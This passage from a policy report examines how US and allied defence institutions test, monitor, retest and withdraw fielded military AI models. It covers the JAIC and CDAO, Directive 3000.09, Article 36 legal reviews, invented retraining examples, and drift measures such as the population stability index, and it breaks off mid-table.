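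The JAIC also had limited power over fielding. It said that its testing team made recommendations, and it did not claim that the team could refuse approval. The JAIC's leaders could presumably hold back a poor model that the JAIC was building. Each service decided whether to field the models it built, subject to the Operational Test Director's powers if the model belonged to a major weapon programme. Once a system was in use, the operating unit controlled it. For example, the regiment's own developers had put the engine model on the regiment's network, and the JAIC described no authority to make them take it down.

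The JAIC was therefore mainly a developer that also gave advice and arranged testing for others. Legal authority alone would not have made it an effective overseer. Tarraf and colleagues judged that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where a failure could endanger people. They wanted the JAIC to lead work on better methods with the Operational Test Director and the officials in charge of research and acquisition. They also wanted every funded AI project to set aside money for testing.

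### Testers inside the builder's office

Pinelis's team tested the products of colleagues in the same organisation, whose director was responsible for getting AI into use. This creates a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest. Somebody has to decide how hard the test conditions should be, what score is good enough and whether a doubtful result justifies missing a delivery date. Congress had created the Operational Test Director in 1983 because the services were making such decisions about weapons they wanted to buy. The JAIC's testers also helped design the mission initiatives to avoid ethical problems, so they might later have to judge whether their own advice had worked.

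The argument for this arrangement is that evaluators need to be close to the technical work. They have to know what a model was trained on to choose test cases that differ from its training data, and faults they find during design are cheaper to fix. Users should be involved early too. Josh Wallin drew this lesson, at the event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, from the case of test pilots who kept switching off an experimental dogfighting program. Its developers could have heard the pilots' objections much sooner.

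John Shanahan, the JAIC's first director (no relation to Patrick Shanahan), went further at the same event, doubting that every wartime update could go back to a central test facility. He suggested that units might have their own specially qualified evaluators. He also warned that competition with China could tempt the Pentagon to cut testing short. These two points are in tension, since an evaluator inside a fighting unit would feel the most pressure to cut testing short.

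The defence of the JAIC's arrangement is convincing about access, but evaluators can have access without working for the developer's boss. The Operational Test Director's staff, for example, can study a programme closely while reporting to someone else. The arrangement probably did little harm for maintenance tools, because mechanics could still rely on their ordinary inspections, but a model that picks out targets needs a second evaluator whose career does not depend on its delivery.

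The contracts with 79 companies could supply outside evaluators, but they did not remove the conflict of interest, because a company that tests a model for the office that owns it has a commercial reason to keep that office happy. The consultancy WestExec Advisors and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed stronger arrangements at the time.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

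Congress was meanwhile considering the related problem of how to keep weapons secure from computer attack after fielding. In the defence act for 2019, it created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (CSC), chaired by Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. The commission is unrelated to the Computer Security Center of the 1980s, which was also abbreviated CSC.

Congress and the President asked the Cyberspace Solarium Commission what strategy would defend the United States against serious cyberattacks, and what policies and laws the strategy would require. The commission conducted more than 300 interviews, and its *CSC Final Report* (2020) contained more than 75 recommendations, most of which concerned civilian government and industry.

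In the defence act for 2016, Congress had told the Pentagon to assess the cyber vulnerabilities of each major weapon system. The commission welcomed that work but found that the department had no permanent process for reassessing systems already in service. In Recommendation 6.2, it proposed that Congress make assessment continuous for both older and new weapons and require an annual progress report.

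The commission also called for assessments of connected systems as well as individual weapons, because an attacker who breaks into one system may be able to disrupt a whole mission that depends on it. It wanted routine stress tests as threats changed and rapid repair of the weaknesses found. It also asked for a separate assessment of every part of the network used to command nuclear forces.

### What became law

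While Congress was working on the defence act for 2021, King, Gallagher and Inglis told the Senate Armed Services Committee that only the Senate's version of the bill included the proposal on weapons. The final act included a version of it in section 1712. A list of the commission's successes published by WisPolitics, a Wisconsin political news service, says this section required a comprehensive plan for annual assessments of major weapon systems. Another section required a plan for protecting nuclear command systems.

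Section 1712 also revised the existing Strategic Cybersecurity Program, whose text appears in the notes to the US Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program* (2020). The section gave the Secretary of Defense until August 2021 to set up the programme for four kinds of mission: nuclear deterrence and strike, selected long-range conventional strikes, offensive cyber operations and homeland missile defence.

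An office at NSA assesses each mission from end to end, including its weapons, infrastructure and the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The office decides which weaknesses are most urgent and helps get them repaired. Congress also required guidance on the Operational Test Director's role in periodic assessments, including those by red teams (groups that imitate an attacker). The text sets no interval between these assessments and does not give the NSA office the power to withdraw a system that fails one.

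The current version of the law, in the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, keeps the same four missions and adds the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to the programme's members. The programme would cover a learned model in a missile defence system if the responsible officials designated that system, but it might well not cover an object detector on an Army reconnaissance drone.

The commission advised Congress and the President, and did not monitor any weapon. Its task was to find consensus on a strategy, and the U.S. House of Representatives heard its findings. The act for 2021 extended the commission to the end of that year, partly so that it could review how the government was carrying out its recommendations. A successor project has continued that review. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published the project's 2025 assessment (FDD, 2025),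 which uses grades such as "On Track" and "Significant Barriers to Implementation". These grades measure how far a recommendation has progressed through law and policy, so a recommendation could receive a good grade while the weapons it concerned remained insecure.

### Security assessment and learned models

The commission wanted weapons tested again when attackers had learned something new, even if nobody had altered the weapon. Under the Rating Maintenance Phase, reassessment had usually followed a new version of the product. The commission's proposal applies to learned models because a frozen detector also needs retesting when attackers learn something new.

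Security assessors can also find ways of damaging a model that an accuracy test would miss. An intruder might replace the model's parameter file, corrupt the examples engineers will use to retrain it, or alter a data feed. The mission-wide approach is especially useful for data feeds, since a feed may belong to another office and pass through several systems before it reaches the model.

But a secure model can still be wrong. If a unit moves its drones from forest to desert, their detector may start to miss vehicles. A red team could attack the drones for a month without getting in and correctly report that their defences were sound. To discover the missed vehicles, someone would have to compare the detector's output with ground truth from the desert. Security and performance assessments can both miss deception through the sensors, because a security team may regard it as a performance problem,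 while performance testers, who work with ordinary images, never see it.

Repairs are also difficult, because engineers who retrain a model to remove a weakness have to test the new version for faults elsewhere. Lawfare warned that the Pentagon may be unable to find and patch even conventional flaws as fast as they appear. Annual assessments could leave a programme office with a longer list of known faults and no more engineers to fix them.

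### The JAIC's absorption into the CDAO

In December 2021 the Pentagon created the post of chief digital and artificial intelligence officer to oversee the JAIC, the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The new officer's organisation, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), absorbed the JAIC during 2022.

Pinelis moved to the CDAO as its chief of AI assurance, so there was some continuity in who led testing. Public accounts of the reorganisation do not give the number of testers on her team who transferred or left. The testing contracts remained in place. *Test and Evaluation Services*, a CDAO leaflet for government buyers, described the new office as the central hub for independent AI testing, available at any stage of a system's life. The office expected an order to take less than 90 days. A model updated every few days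 could go through dozens of versions before the testers started work, though 90 days may be quick for government purchasing.

By January 2023 the CDAO had merged the main parts of the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform, into Advana, the department's data analysis system. In September 2025 the CDAO told GAO that it had ended support for the Foundation and that users had adopted other tools.

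## What written rules require after fielding, 2020–2026

The JAIC could advise the owner of a fielded model to test it again but could not require it. Any such requirement depends on written rules, and governments wrote many between 2020 and 2026. Most call for testing throughout a system's life. Few define which changes require a new test, and few name the person who must take a failing system out of service.

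| Instrument | Force | Systems covered | Change that calls for a new test or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Ethical Principles, 2020 | Internal order | All Department of Defense AI | None named |
| NATO principles of responsible use, 2021 | Political commitment | AI used by NATO and its members | None named |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Internal order | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Any change after initial operational testing; new senior approval if the differences are substantial |
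| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | All military AI | Learning or updating in use |
| British JSP 936, 2024, with the principles of 2022 | Internal order | AI across British defence | Learning over time, or use in a new context |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Treaty | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Disputed |

### Principles and plans, 2020–2022

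In February 2020 Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five AI Ethical Principles, which require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system must have well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. A governable system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

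Governability is a property of a system's design. A programme office can largely achieve it by fitting a working off switch, and the principle does not require anyone to look for unintended behaviour or name the person who should use the switch. It works better for a drone that flies off course, because the operator can see that something is wrong, than for a detector that has slowly begun to miss vehicles, because the user sees only an image without a label.

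Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks followed in May 2021 with six tenets for putting the principles into practice. One, on service members' trust, calls for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. This is more specific than the principles, but Hicks told the department to build the framework without setting an interval or threshold for any particular system.

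NATO's members agreed on six AI principles in October 2021. The principles on reliability and governability closely follow the American wording, including the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A year later the allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members from each country, and in early 2023 it began work on a certification standard for new AI projects. The board is advisory and cannot inspect a national system or order a member to withdraw one, so supervision after fielding is left to each country.

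In June 2022 Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the plan for carrying out the American tenets. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) recounts that she rejected the idea that a final check before fielding was enough. The plan has 64 lines of effort, according to GAO, and assigns them to offices across the department. The CDAO provides guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work. One of the first tasks they completed was to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. An office could finish a task like that without measuring a fielded model. The plan's main products were tools and procedures that programmes might use later.

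### Autonomous weapons and the 2023 declaration

Directive 3000.09 applies to fewer systems but sets more requirements for them. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Neither kind has to use machine learning. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a defence official said that AI would probably play a growing part in such weapons but that some would not use it.

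Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the weapons must also work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow termination and withstand enemy manipulation. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

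After initial operational testing, the directive requires new verification and testing for any change to a weapon, including a rerun of software tests to check that critical safety features still work. Under a separate rule, senior officials must approve the changed weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

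The testing rule is demanding for retrained models, because retraining clearly changes the weapon. It is weaker when the model stays the same but conditions change. Someone must first notice that the surroundings or the enemy's countermeasures differ from those in the approval, and the directive leaves that to the people who run the system. The ordinary chain of command keeps the power to stop using a weapon.

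The directive's limited coverage is a larger gap. It does not apply to unarmed drones, so a detector on a reconnaissance drone can inform strike decisions without being subject to it. Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition in regulation.

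Simmons-Edler and colleagues would cover such systems by basing oversight on what a system does. They propose extra oversight for a system if machine learning is necessary to its function and if it helps to choose targets or advises on lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Maven would probably qualify, but the maintenance tools would not, which is a sensible distinction.

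A month after the new directive, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers more than the directive does, including decision support and other AI that is not part of a weapon. Under it, endorsing states should test military AI across its whole life and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. For systems that keep learning or updating, they should make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, for example by monitoring. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

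### The British directive and the American test manual

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own AI principles in 2022. The reliability principle requires regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly when the system learns over time or moves to a new context. The mention of context means the principle also covers a detector that no longer learns but that a unit takes from forest to desert. In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into detailed instructions in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, so there is at least one person to ask about a system that has gone unchecked.

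Simmons-Edler and colleagues think Britain's 2024 guidance is a stronger foundation than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. They cite its provision for certification, outside audits and prohibitions on delegating certain decisions to machines, but object that it is not a binding regulatory framework. The objection is correct in that no regulator or court enforces the guidance. Within the ministry, however, staff must follow the first part of a Joint Service Publication, so it binds them much as the directive binds Pentagon staff. Both governments can rewrite or waive their rules without legislative approval.

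In December 2024, the US Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It requires testers to hold back data that is independent of the developer's. This would improve any retest, because a developer can otherwise retrain a model until it passes the known examples. The manual also introduced data cards, which document what a dataset contains.

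Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, finds that the services still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Each service's test authority decides which statistical methods are valid, how many samples a test needs and which enemy attacks to simulate. If the Air Force certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to accept or even read the Air Force's evidence. They might also have to reformat their own data first, because the services label data differently. Some repetition is worthwhile because ships differ from aircraft, but the same problem would recur with every update that two services share.

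The manual's exclusion of generative AI, and so of the language model in Maven, matters more with each year.

### Federal AI rules and national security systems

Civilian agencies have stricter rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued one memorandum on using AI (M-25-21) and another on buying it (M-25-22). M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before they use it, and to monitor it afterwards. They must stop using any system that they cannot make meet the memorandum's requirements.

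M-25-22 deals with contracts. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), M-25-22 supports terms for continued testing and monitoring, and recommends that agencies control their own test data and make it representative of conditions in use. It also provides for returning to an earlier version, and for performance standards that a new version must meet before the agency deploys it.

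Both memoranda exempt AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems used for intelligence, for the command and control of forces, inside a weapon, or to directly fulfil a military mission. Routine administration, such as payroll and personnel management, does not count. The memoranda might therefore require the Pentagon to monitor a program that screens job applicants, but they do not apply to a target detector.

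The Biden administration had partly filled this gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. An accompanying framework required agencies to test high-impact national security AI and keep checking it while it was in use. President Trump revoked the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as outdated and burdensome.

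The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for rigorous testing but leaves officials to set the details. It gave them 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, which should be consistent with M-25-21 to the extent appropriate. It also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI, including methods for maintaining high-security systems after fielding. How much monitoring presidential policy requires of the armed forces now depends largely on those documents.

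### What changed in 2026

Two provisions of Trump's memorandum apply directly to fielded models. The first defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, which requires more than an off switch. The second directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from secretly replacing a model that testers have approved. However, a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also need an official's approval to switch off its own product.

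The memorandum also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review is a reasonable response to fast-changing technology if reviewers look at how weapons have performed in use, which the order does not require.

A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions within the existing directive. The deadline fell on 3 September. No announcement of a new version had surfaced by the start of December, though the department may have issued the new version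 without announcing it.

The Joint Staff approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the text. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, whereas people now initiate the actions. It says this would require clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the military moves toward such systems, much more will depend on whether the people monitoring them can tell when a model has become less accurate.

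The department can also set aside its own rules. Courtney reports that the January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive any requirement that does not come from statute, which would include Directive 3000.09 and the test manual. Congress's requirements are harder to avoid. The defence act for 2026 required the department to write a policy on AI security and governance within 180 days, covering the whole life of a system and threats such as tampering with models. It also required a team to develop department-wide standards for the performance and testing of AI models. How often anyone retests a model will depend on the rules the department writes under these provisions.

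Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed in September 2026, bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also treat delay as a risk in itself, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The official announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits the ban to reviews of the same system, use and configuration. Retraining arguably creates a new configuration, which would allow a service to review the weapon again. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

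A criterion based on new risk is better than one based on the size of a change, because a small change can be dangerous and a large one harmless. But someone has to test the new version to find out whether it creates a new risk, so an office that takes the memorandum as a reason to skip the test will have no evidence either way.

### Legal reviews of new and updated weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. In these reviews, the state's lawyers ask, for example, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since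 1974.

Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and no international body checks the results. Article 36 also does not expressly require states to monitor a weapon after adopting it. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

The dispute over updates is about when a changed weapon becomes "new". In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advised states to review weapons again after modifying them, particularly if the modifications alter a weapon's function. But engineers who retrain a detector usually mean to keep its function, such as finding vehicles, the same.

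One view is that the original legal review still covers a system after its parameters change, because the lawyers approved a type of weapon for its normal use, not a particular set of parameters. Armies routinely adjust weapons without consulting lawyers about each change. If every update needed a review, a detector updated weekly would need 52 a year, and even the ten days that Hegseth's memorandum generally allows for reviewing a counter-drone weapon would be longer than the week between updates.

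The opposing view is that the lawyers relied on test results from the old version. This is more persuasive for a learned model than for most equipment, because a lawyer can judge a new bolt from a drawing, but only testing can show how well a retrained detector distinguishes an army lorry from a farmer's. The first review could answer the practical objection by stating the error rates that the lawyers' approval depends on. Engineers could then update the model freely within those limits and return to the lawyers when a version exceeded them.

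International talks have not settled what states must do after they field these systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, which call for legal reviews of new weapons and for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. They then gave their group of experts a mandate to draft elements of a possible instrument for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 to hold separate consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025.

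Because the talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, an agreement might not affect advisory systems such as Maven. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also doubt that a fixed treaty could keep up with the technology. They prefer a voluntary group of states that would keep revising shared standards, while each government tested its own weapons with its own staff. Such a group would be easier to start, but a state with a badly performing weapon could stay out.

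### The rules applied to an imaginary targeting programme

Some weaknesses in written rules appear only when a programme office tries to turn them into a plan. Lugo and Davis, one of whom has worked in defence acquisition, looked for such weaknesses in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They listed the main documents a programme office would consult and applied them to two imaginary programmes. This method, called policy scenario analysis, is meant to find problems before real programmes run into them.

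The first programme was a targeting system that combined camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It ran on local hardware near the front, where communications could fail, so its staff could not count on a central office to monitor or update it. The second was ordinary software that planned fuel-efficient flights from known data on aircraft, weather and airspace. Comparing the two would show whether any vagueness in the rules was a general fault of the pathway, affecting both programmes, or was related to AI, affecting only the targeting system.

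Lugo and Davis assessed guidance on five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight. They rated the guidance explicit if it gave a direct instruction, assigned a role, set a trigger or specified what a document must contain. They rated it partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if they found nothing useful. For the targeting system, they rated the guidance on testing explicit and the guidance on the other four concerns partial. They found the existing guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner.

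For management after fielding, they found explicit requirements for monitoring and for controlling updates. They considered drift detection only partly covered, because no document gives a baseline for recognising a shift in the data or a threshold for retraining. They found no point at which someone must decide whether declining performance or a changed model requires action. They warn that without one, an office may treat a materially different model as an ordinary software update.

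Two of the other partial ratings also affect systems in use. The guidance does not clearly require a record linking each release to its training data, parameters, software and settings. Without one, investigators might be unable to tell whether poisoned data, a tampered model or a software flaw caused a bad strike, and engineers might not know which earlier version was safe to restore. The pathway has no fixed point at which a reviewer checks that operators can override the system.

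The explicit rating for monitoring depends on M-25-22, which exempts national security systems. A system that recommends targets from signals intelligence is almost certainly a national security system. A real programme office could adopt the memorandum's terms voluntarily, but would not have to. Without M-25-22, monitoring would probably be only partly covered as well.

The study has other limits. One person did all the rating, so we can't tell whether a second analyst would have agreed. It covers the planning phase, and a programme with a vague plan may still employ people who monitor its model well. Its list of principal documents omits Directive 3000.09 and DoD Manual 5000.101, which both deal with testing and could have filled some gaps. But neither sets a general threshold for drift, so the finding about the missing decision point is probably sound.

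### Two views of one retrained detector

The missing decision point and the argument over legal reviews are both mainly about how much a model has to change before it needs a new evaluation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticised Directive 3000.09 in 2025 for not defining a "substantial" model update or indicating how often to evaluate models that engineers retrain or that keep learning in use. They report that critics, including some in the defence industry, fear that weapons will enter service without rigorous review.

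The argument for loose wording is that the department's systems differ widely. Lugo and Davis accept local tailoring as one way for the software pathway to accommodate this variety, but they worry that good solutions will stay inside individual offices. Courtney thinks the case for fielding a sonar classifier should differ from the case for fielding an aircraft tracker, but he sees the lack of a common standard of evidence across the services as a problem. There is also precedent for loose wording, since NSA rated computer products for years without finding an objective measure of "too much" change, and those products were simpler than a learned model.

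Suppose an attack drone selects vehicles by itself within a set area, so Directive 3000.09 clearly applies. The enemy starts hiding its vehicles under netting, and the drone's detector misses many of them. Engineers add pictures of netted vehicles to the training data and retrain the model. The figures below are invented.

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the open, found | 156 of 160 | 154 of 160 |
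| Targets under netting, found | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| All targets found | 180 of 200 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Civilian lorries with covered loads, wrongly flagged | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| All non-targets wrongly flagged | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The new version finds more targets, and its overall false alarm rate is unchanged. However, it is four times as likely as the old version to mistake a covered civilian lorry for a target, presumably because a tarpaulin looks like camouflage netting.

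The directive requires the engineers to retest the weapon because they have changed it, but it is debatable whether senior officials must approve it again. The programme manager can argue that the design, mission, targets and area are the same and that retraining has restored the performance the officials approved. An evaluator can reply that the enemy's countermeasures have changed and that the algorithm now treats civilian lorries differently. Both are fair readings of "substantially", so the critics are right that the word does not settle the case.

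A precise definition of "substantial" could easily be worse. If it meant a rise of more than one percentage point in either overall error rate, this update would pass without review. If it meant any retraining, officials would have to approve this update and every harmless weekly correction, and they would soon stop reading them closely.

Leaving the matter to the programme's judgment works only if the programme decided in advance to count covered lorries separately. If it waits until the new version is ready, the office that wants to field that version will also decide whether fifteen more lorries in every hundred are acceptable.

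Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want benchmarks suited to the task rather than one fixed standard for every system, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Lugo and Davis recommend that each AI programme's support plan define its own triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an earlier version and seeking new approval. For this drone, the plan could set a limit of 8% for covered lorries, agreed beforehand by an independent evaluator, and require the whole test set to be run on every version. The retrained detector would exceed that limit and go back for approval. A maintenance tool could have much looser limits under the same rule.

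Written limits of this kind depend on someone thinking of the right categories. If farmers in the area started covering their loads only after the original tests, the test set might contain no covered lorries, and the retrained detector would pass.

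## How a fielded model is measured, retested and withdrawn

An 8% limit on covered lorries is useful only if someone measures the detector's performance in service. Most images in service never get the ground truth that every test image has, so a programme office has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, backed up by a small number of cases that people have checked.

A hypothetical detector can show how measurement, retesting and withdrawal fit together. It runs on unarmed reconnaissance drones, marks military vehicles in the video and sends the marked images to an analyst, who decides whether to report them.

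### Official guidance since 2024

The CDAO has written four frameworks for testing AI, which cover the model by itself, the model inside a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance on realistic missions. Its 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, present the frameworks to testers and warn that testing "cannot stop at deployment".

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises these frameworks and sets out its own four-step approach, in which testers evaluate the data, then the model, then the complete system, and finally track the system in the field. Tracking requires a plan for detecting drift and measures that show when to retrain. The programme also needs enough people and equipment to repeat the earlier steps, which could be expensive. An ordinary programme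 can reduce its test team after fielding, but the guidebook calls for an AI programme to keep funding one.

The CDAO also offers the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of shared programming libraries. It is aimed first at models that classify images or find objects in them, so it would suit the invented detector well. One library measures how far two datasets differ, another simulates realistic changes to images, and a third looks for probable labelling mistakes. JATIC tests only models, partly so that the same tools work for many missions. A programme office has to find other ways to test the drone, the data link and the analyst.

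The most recent survey of monitoring practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers, and reports wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few trusted methods for doing it. The report is mainly about civilian uses of generative AI, though Pentagon staff attended the workshops. It is good evidence of which problems practitioners run into, but it does not measure how common each one is.

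### Recording what was approved

Before fielding, the programme office needs to write down exactly what the evaluators tested. A model card describes the model's type, intended uses and known weaknesses. A data card records where the training and test data came from, when and why they were collected, and how developers altered them.

The record should also cover the camera, the image-processing software and the confidence threshold above which the detector marks an object. Raising that threshold changes what the analyst sees without changing the model's parameters.

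The operating limits mostly show where evaluators have evidence, since a detector can still fail at scattered points within them. The hypothetical detector is approved for daylight flights between 300 and 1,000 metres with one type of camera. Half of its test images showed forest, 30% farmland and 20% towns. It may work well at dusk, but nobody has grounds for relying on it then.

The office also needs a baseline, which is a record of the detector's results in each kind of terrain and its usual number of alerts. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. A baseline is easy to record during the tests but difficult to reconstruct later, especially if the contractor has not handed over the test data.

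### Logging inputs, outputs and user actions

A drone that saves ten images a second, at two megabytes each, collects 288 gigabytes in a four-hour flight. Few units could send that much over a military data link. But if the drone records only 200 bytes of data about each image, such as its brightness, the drone's position and the detector's output, the log comes to about 29 megabytes. Saving one full image in every thousand, chosen at random, adds 288 megabytes and gives people images to label later.

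The Department of Defense guidebook points out that such recording may not be necessary for any single mission. It takes space, power and money that the drone's designers could use for something else, so testers have to ask for it early in the design.

The log should also show whether the analyst accepted, rejected or ignored each alert. A sudden rise in rejections is a useful warning, but analysts' responses are not ground truth, since analysts may accept the detector's mistakes, just as mechanics may accept a wrong maintenance code. Surveys could provide extra feedback, but one participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

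Communications are a more serious problem in war. A unit under jamming may deliver its logs days late, and a drone the enemy shoots down may deliver none. The logs that arrive will tend to come from quieter sectors, where detection is easier. Workshop participants also asked how to monitor a system on a secure network with no outside connection, which Rao and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. A unit could carry its logs out on a disk, but the office would learn about a failure only after the disk arrived.

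### Comparing service with the tests

The office can compare the terrain in the logs with the terrain in the tests by using a map and the drone's position, so nobody has to label an image. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The office sorts the images into bins, takes the reference share r and the current share c for each bin, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c/r)

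Suppose the unit moves towards a city, and the share of town images doubles.

| Terrain | Share in tests (r) | Share now (c) | (c − r) × ln(c/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Farmland | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Town | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

The index is zero if no share has changed. Otherwise it is positive, because c − r and ln(c/r) always have the same sign. Banks that use it for credit models often treat a value above 0.25 as a large shift, but that threshold has no special meaning for a detector.

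An index of 0.24 shows that the mixture of images has changed, but not whether the detector is making more mistakes. If the detector is right 90% of the time in forest and farmland and 95% of the time in towns, the change raises its overall accuracy from 91% to 92%. If it is right only 70% of the time in towns, accuracy falls from 86% to 82%. The index is the same in both cases, and it can even stay at zero while accuracy falls sharply, for example if the enemy starts using civilian lorries in the same terrain as before.

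The choice of bins also affects the index. With 100 new images and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.02 for three bins and about 0.2 for twenty, so an office that used too many bins would see an apparent shift almost every week. An empty bin makes the formula unusable unless the office merges it with another.

To detect changes less obvious than a change of terrain, engineers can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), US Navy engineers Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues trained autoencoders on small grey pictures of digits rotated within a certain range, then tested them on digits rotated by up to 100 degrees. The rebuilding error tended to grow as the digits were rotated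 further outside the training range. This is encouraging for a method that needs no labels, but drone video varies in far more ways than rotated digits do.

### What confidence scores can show

Detectors usually give each marked object a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers call the scores calibrated if they match how often the detector is right, so that about 80% of the objects scored 0.8 are military vehicles. With calibrated scores, an office could estimate precision without labels. If 1,000 alerts had an average score of 0.9, about 900 should be right.

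Calibration can fail at the same time as accuracy. Scores that were calibrated in the forest may be much too high in a town. The office can find this out only by checking some alerts. If 70 out of 100 checked alerts were right and their average score was 0.9, the scores were 20 percentage points too high on average. The detector also scores only the objects it marks, so the office can't learn from the scores about the vehicles it missed.

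Goodman and colleagues could not measure live accuracy directly, so they used the model's confidence instead. In their trials the two tended to fall together, and low confidence set off warnings. Falling confidence is therefore a good reason to label more images, but high confidence is weaker evidence that the model is still accurate, particularly against an enemy who builds convincing decoys.

### How many labelled cases are enough

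To estimate accuracy, people have to check a sample of images. If the model is correct on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Labelled cases | Margin when about 90% are correct |
|---|---|
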